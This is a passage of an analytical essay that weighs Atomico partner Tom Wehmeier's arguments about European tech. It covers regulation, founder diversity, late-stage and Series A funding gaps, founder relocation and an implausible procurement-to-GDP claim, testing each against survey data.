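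The survey gives little reason to treat AI rules as the main obstacle. Respondents other than policymakers chose the three most significant regulatory barriers to starting or growing a company. "Data and AI regulation" came fifth of 14, behind market fragmentation, taxation, access to capital markets and labour law. Since that category also includes data protection, the AI Act alone would presumably have ranked no higher. The Act could still do harm, especially to companies in the industries it covers most strictly.

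On safety, State of European Tech says that responsible innovation means "building the right guardrails at speed" and need not slow anyone down. Wehmeier's press comments on the 2025 edition covered sovereignty and reform, but not AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or catastrophic risk.

### Founders whom investors overlook

In the Orrick podcast, Wehmeier argued that investors have blind spots about which founders they fund, as well as about markets. He said that without progress on diversity, the industry was "capping the total addressable market" for ideas and talent. Investors use that term for the most that a product could ever sell.

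Wehmeier called the 2021 funding figures "grim". All-women teams raised 1.1% of the capital and mixed teams 8.8%, and these shares had barely moved in five years. In a separate study that Atomico commissioned from Extend Ventures, Black founders received 1.8%. He was somewhat encouraged by the growing number of billion-dollar companies founded by women. The Dutch navigation company TomTom became Europe's first in 2005, a second followed ten years later, and by 2022 there were dozens.

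The 2025 edition showed a new decline, with mixed teams receiving 22% of the money in rounds from Series B onwards, down from 32% in 2016. Women-only teams had founded about 6% of companies over twenty years but raised a smaller share of the capital at every stage. Only one of the year's ten largest rounds went to a mixed team, the German healthcare company Amboss, and none of the top 50 went to a women-only team. The 22% does not show that mixed teams have gained since 2021, because Wehmeier's 8.8% figure from that year covered rounds of every size. The 2025 data exclude rounds for which the founders' gender was unknown.

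These numbers show that funding is unequally divided, but they can't show whether investors are missing good companies, as Wehmeier also claims. That claim needs evidence about how the companies perform. If investors hold women to a higher standard, the women they back should, on average, do better than the men they back.

In 2022 Wehmeier said he was proud that the report had helped put diversity on the industry's agenda. None of the five measures in the 2025 Scorecard tracks diversity, and none of the 12 proposals is specifically about women or ethnic minorities.

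## Where the evidence supports and contradicts his case

Wehmeier and his co-authors proposed reforms in 2025 that will help only if they are right about what holds European technology companies back. Other investors blame different causes, and some of Atomico's own data support their view.

### Regulation or dependence on American platforms

In the 2025 report, Zennström lists over-regulation alongside retaining talent and the shortage of growth capital, and Atomico does not call it the single greatest obstacle. The finding that 70% of founders consider the rules restrictive shows the direction of the effect but not its size, because Atomico asked only whether the regulatory environment was supportive or restrictive. A founder who loses a week a year to paperwork would give the same answer as one whom the rules nearly bankrupted.

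In *Europe has the talent and funding to win at AI* (2026), Pär-Jörgen Pärson, a partner at the venture firm Northzone, calls blaming Brussels a reflex. He thinks the real problem is dependence on seven American companies. A European AI startup typically rents computing power from Microsoft or Amazon, advertises on Google or Meta, and reaches its customers through Apple's or Google's app store. It therefore pays companies that increasingly compete with it. As it grows, its lead investor will probably be American too.

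Pärson's remedies are mostly regulatory. He wants the EU to use its Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, to make those platforms open up to European rivals on fair terms. He also wants to stop users' data from passing automatically to whoever owns the infrastructure. He agrees with Atomico that badly designed rules hurt small companies, and gives the example of the GDPR, which the American giants handled by hiring compliance teams while European publishers struggled. He discloses in his article that Northzone could gain from the changes he proposes.

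His historical precedent is weaker than he suggests. Pärson credits the 1984 break-up of AT&T with producing mobile telephony, but commercial mobile service had started the year before.

Founders seem less worried about this dependence than Pärson is. The venture firm AVP surveyed more than 100 founders in Europe and the United States for its 2026 index. Among the Europeans, 62% ran primarily or entirely on American cloud and AI providers, but fewer than one in four said they cared, according to Startups Magazine's *Europe's startups are hooked on US infrastructure*. The sample is small, and the result doesn't refute Pärson, because each founder may sensibly choose the best supplier available today even if their combined choices leave Europe with little bargaining power.

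Investors often complain about regulation, but few call it their main concern. In June 2026 the European Investment Fund, an EU-backed investor in venture funds, surveyed 538 fund managers. According to EIF (2026), 76% thought the regulatory environment for AI was worse in the EU than in the United States. But only 8% named regulatory uncertainty as their main concern about investing in AI, compared with 17% who named dependence on American infrastructure, while 47% worried most that a few global winners would take most of the returns.

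Atomico's own survey had similar results. When the firm asked venture investors what kept them from investing more in Europe, regulation came seventh of 12 barriers, and the lack of companies willing to buy startups came first. Atomico also wrote that regulation "barely registers" when startups explain why selling to large customers is hard.

Atomico could reply that regulation does much of its damage indirectly, since a company slowed by differing national laws may describe its problem as a lack of customers or capital. That is plausible, and market fragmentation topped the survey's list of regulatory barriers. But this argument supports common European rules, which the 28th regime would provide, and not necessarily fewer rules.

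It also counts for little against the EU AI Act, which already applies across the whole EU. A defender of the Act can add that American companies must follow it when they sell there, so it doesn't favour them in the European market. The duties for high-risk systems had not taken effect when founders answered the 2025 survey, so any harm those duties had caused by then came from preparation and uncertainty. Some founders also see a commercial benefit in Europe's reputation for caution. Mati Staniszewski, co-founder of the AI voice company ElevenLabs, says in the report that the best teams use Europe's "trust-centric values as an edge, not a brake". He also asks for clearer and more predictable regulation. Small companies have a legitimate grievance about regulation, because the fixed cost of compliance takes a larger share of their budget.

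Once the delayed duties apply in December 2027, researchers could measure the harm by checking whether startups whose products the Act classes as high-risk fall behind similar startups outside that class in sales and funding. Pärson's theory needs a different test, such as whether European app developers grow faster once a platform has to open up.

### Late-stage money and the missing Series A rounds

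Atomico's case for more late-stage capital starts from its finding that European companies founded in 2016 were half as likely as American ones to raise $50 million. It also counted three times as many investors taking part in rounds of that size in the United States as in Europe.

Very large rounds became much more common in Europe in 2026. Rajan and Allaway listed four rounds of more than €1 billion in the first quarter, and nine of the ten largest went to AI companies. Those ten deals made up 39% of all the money raised that quarter. In the third quarter companies raised €27.8 billion in 732 deals, an average of about €38 million each, according to Tech.eu's *Europe's tech funding rebounds to €27.8B, fuelled by billion-euro mega-rounds* (2026).

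Some of this money is debt, which is not the kind of funding Atomico says is missing. Cloover, a German company in clean energy and finance, raised just over €1 billion in one of the four giant rounds, of which only €22 million was equity and the rest was debt.

The gap with the United States also widened. According to PitchBook, American AI companies raised about seven times as much as European ones in 2025. By 20 March 2026, American companies had already raised €181.5 billion that year, slightly more than in the whole of 2025 and 14 times the European total of €12.7 billion. Atomico is therefore right that European companies have much less money than their American competitors.

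It is less clear that good European AI companies lack funding. In the EIF survey, 35% of fund managers saw an excess of later-stage venture funding for AI companies, 39% thought it adequate and 26% thought it insufficient. Yet 87% said access to capital for AI was worse in the EU than in the United States. These answers are consistent if the managers think American investors are overpaying, and 86% did consider AI companies overvalued globally. However, the question about later-stage funding did not specify Europe, so some managers may have been thinking of the whole world.

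Antler's research suggests that more companies get stuck much earlier. Tech.eu reported that 23.3% of the European startups that raised seed rounds between 2008 and 2019 went on to raise a Series A, compared with fewer than one in ten now. The number of Series A deals has fallen by 45% since 2021. Antler's *European Founder Report 2026* (Klink, 2026) describes a "two-tier" system in which there has never been a better or harder time to be a founder in Europe.

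The early stage matters even to someone who only wants large companies. Suppose 1,000 startups raise seed money, 100 of them reach Series A, and ten of those later raise $50 million. If late-stage investors doubled the odds after Series A, 20 companies would raise that much. If the Series A rate returned to 23.3% instead, 233 companies would reach Series A and about 23 would raise $50 million. In practice the last figure would be lower, because the extra companies would include many that investors had good reason to turn down.

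The decline is probably smaller than Antler's comparison implies. A startup that raised seed money in 2025 has had little time to reach Series A, while one from 2015 has had more than a decade. Unless Antler gave every group the same number of years, part of the fall will disappear as the newer companies age. Comparing deal counts with 2021 is also a comparison with a boom year. Atomico avoids the problem of company age by tracking each group for 12 months. It found that 15% of companies that raised a Series A in the first half of 2024 had raised their next round within a year, about double the rate for the previous year's group. Antler also invests at the earliest stages, so it has as much interest in finding a shortage there as Atomico has in finding one at later stages.

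Wehmeier calls for more than late-stage money. Portugal rose from 14th to 10th place in Europe by capital invested, mainly because of a single round raised by the drone maker Tekever. In written answers to the Portuguese newspaper Jornal Económico, Wehmeier said the country needed more companies able to raise capital at every stage to repeat this rise (Alves, 2026, *Tom Wehmeier (Atomico)*).

He could also argue that the two shortages are connected. A Series A investor who expects nobody to fund the next round has less reason to invest. Venture firms also struggle to raise money themselves. Rajan (2026), in *2025 Annual European Venture Report*, called 2025 the most constrained year on record for European venture fundraising. LPs hesitate to commit new money until sales and listings return some of what they have already invested. That fits Atomico's finding that venture investors regard the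 lack of buyers and the shallow stock markets as the two biggest barriers. If they are right, more pension money would help for a while, but the shortage would return unless exits improved.

The Scaleup Europe Fund, an EU-backed fund for growing technology companies, may provide better evidence. In December 2026 it led a Series B round for a Munich quantum computing company, according to Tech.eu's *planqc raises Series B led by Scaleup Europe Fund* (2026). Once it has made enough investments, researchers could compare the companies it backed with those it narrowly rejected. If the rejected companies soon raise as much money elsewhere and grow just as fast, they did not lack late-stage capital.

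### Whether founders are leaving

Atomico disputes the common belief that most of Europe's best founders leave for the United States. More than 80% of European founders build their companies in Europe, and the share with American headquarters fell from 10% for companies started in 2016 to 8% for those started in 2025. Among AI founders, the share building in Europe rose from 74% to 81%. But the share with American headquarters rose from 10% to 18% among seasoned founders, meaning those who have started companies before, held top jobs at leading technology companies or raised a lot of money.

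These figures are compatible because seasoned founders are a minority. Suppose they make up 100 of every 1,000 European founders. In 2016, 10 of them and 90 of the others would have had American headquarters, or 10% of the total. In 2025, 18 of them and 62 of the others would have, or 8%. The total falls even though seasoned founders are now nearly twice as likely to choose the United States. AI founders are a separate category that includes people from both groups.

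People who had already worked abroad for more than a decade account for roughly three-quarters of the rise in the share of seasoned founders with American headquarters. They made up 42% of such founders in the 2016 group and 56% in the 2025 group. As a share of all seasoned founders, these long-term emigrants grew from about 4% to 10%, while people who had left within the previous three years grew from about 4% to 6%. Atomico sees the long-term emigrants as people Europe might win back.

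The headquarters figures can overstate or understate how much company activity leaves Europe. A founder can register a company in Delaware to please American investors while living in Berlin and employing everyone there, and Atomico acknowledges that an American headquarters doesn't always mean the founder moved. A company with a European address may also do much of its growing elsewhere. Nearly half of the sales jobs that later-stage European startups create outside their home country are in the United States.

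Atomico also classifies founders as European by the country of their first job. Someone who grew up in Poland and took a first job in California doesn't count, so the figures miss people who left Europe before starting work. The report cites Mira Murati, the Albanian-born former chief technology officer of OpenAI, as an example of lost talent, but she would count as European in its data only if her first job was in Europe.

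Another chart shows that around 18% of seed-stage companies with European founders have headquarters outside Europe, compared with about 30% at Series C and beyond. HSBC Innovation Banking's foreword presents this as more than 30% of repeat founders relocating, while Slush puts the share at over one in four. Some founders certainly relocate, but the pattern would appear even if none did, because companies in the United States find it easier to raise large rounds and so more of them survive to Series C. Atomico also assumed for this chart that founders come from wherever they live now, which excludes Europeans who moved to America with their companies.

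People who worry about founder flight can fairly answer that averages matter little in a business where a few companies produce most of the value. Losing ten experienced founders could hurt Europe more than keeping 100 beginners would help it. Atomico's best evidence against this is that 87% of billion-dollar companies of European origin still have their headquarters in Europe. That figure probably leaves out companies that Europeans started in the United States, as many long-term emigrants do.

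Europe may well be attracting or producing more founders at the same time. Mannelli reported in *Startup, il 2026 è da record* (November 2026) that a third of founders lived in Europe. The number of founders living in Europe can rise while experienced people leave, if enough newcomers arrive. To measure the loss, researchers would have to follow people who grew up or studied in Europe, whatever their first job, and record where they live, employ staff and pay tax.

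### Procurement and a doubling of GDP

The State of European Tech report has much weaker evidence for the benefits of innovation procurement, meaning public purchases intended to develop new products or get them into early use. It claims a gain of 15% of GDP per person, or roughly €6,000, for each extra percentage point, a claim that already failed the comparison with South Korea. Wehmeier has not made this claim himself in any of the interviews or press comments described here.

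A 15% gain for one point becomes a doubling for five through compounding (1.15^5 = 2.01), and the report calls the effect "exponential". The United States spends 20% of procurement on innovation, 11 points more than Europe. By the same rule, matching the American share would multiply Europe's GDP per person by 4.7, from about €40,000 to €186,000. Actual American GDP per person is about twice the EU's at market exchange rates, and the gap is smaller after adjusting for prices.

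The estimate is still implausible without compounding, since eleven gains of 15% of today's GDP would make Europe 2.65 times as rich. The Scorecard's target for 2030 is over 20%. If the claim were true, meeting that target alone would make Europeans more than twice as rich as Americans are now.

The small amount of money makes the claim even less plausible. Public procurement is about 14% of GDP in the EU, so one percentage point of it is 0.14% of GDP, or about €56 per person. Governments would redirect this money from other purchases rather than spend more. For GDP per person to rise by €6,000, each redirected euro would have to produce more than €100 of extra output.

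In its text, Atomico attributes the estimate only to unnamed "studies". The size and shape of the effect suggest that it comes from a comparison of countries in which richer ones tended to spend more of their procurement on innovation. Such a comparison can't show that the spending made them rich. Wealthy countries have more technology companies to buy from and officials with more experience of buying complicated products, and they can better afford purchases that fail. In a line fitted to data from a group of countries, all of those advantages would appear as effects of procurement.

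Atomico has a reasonable case for more innovation procurement without this number. A government contract can keep a company in business between a working prototype and its first commercial customers, which matters most in deep tech, where development takes years. The EU set a 20% target for innovation procurement in 2014. Researchers could estimate the benefit by comparing the sales, hiring and survival of companies that narrowly won such contracts with those of companies that narrowly lost. They would have to subtract whatever the government gave up by not buying the cheaper or more familiar product. The resulting estimate would probably be a small fraction of 15% of GDP, but it might still be large enough to justify the policy.
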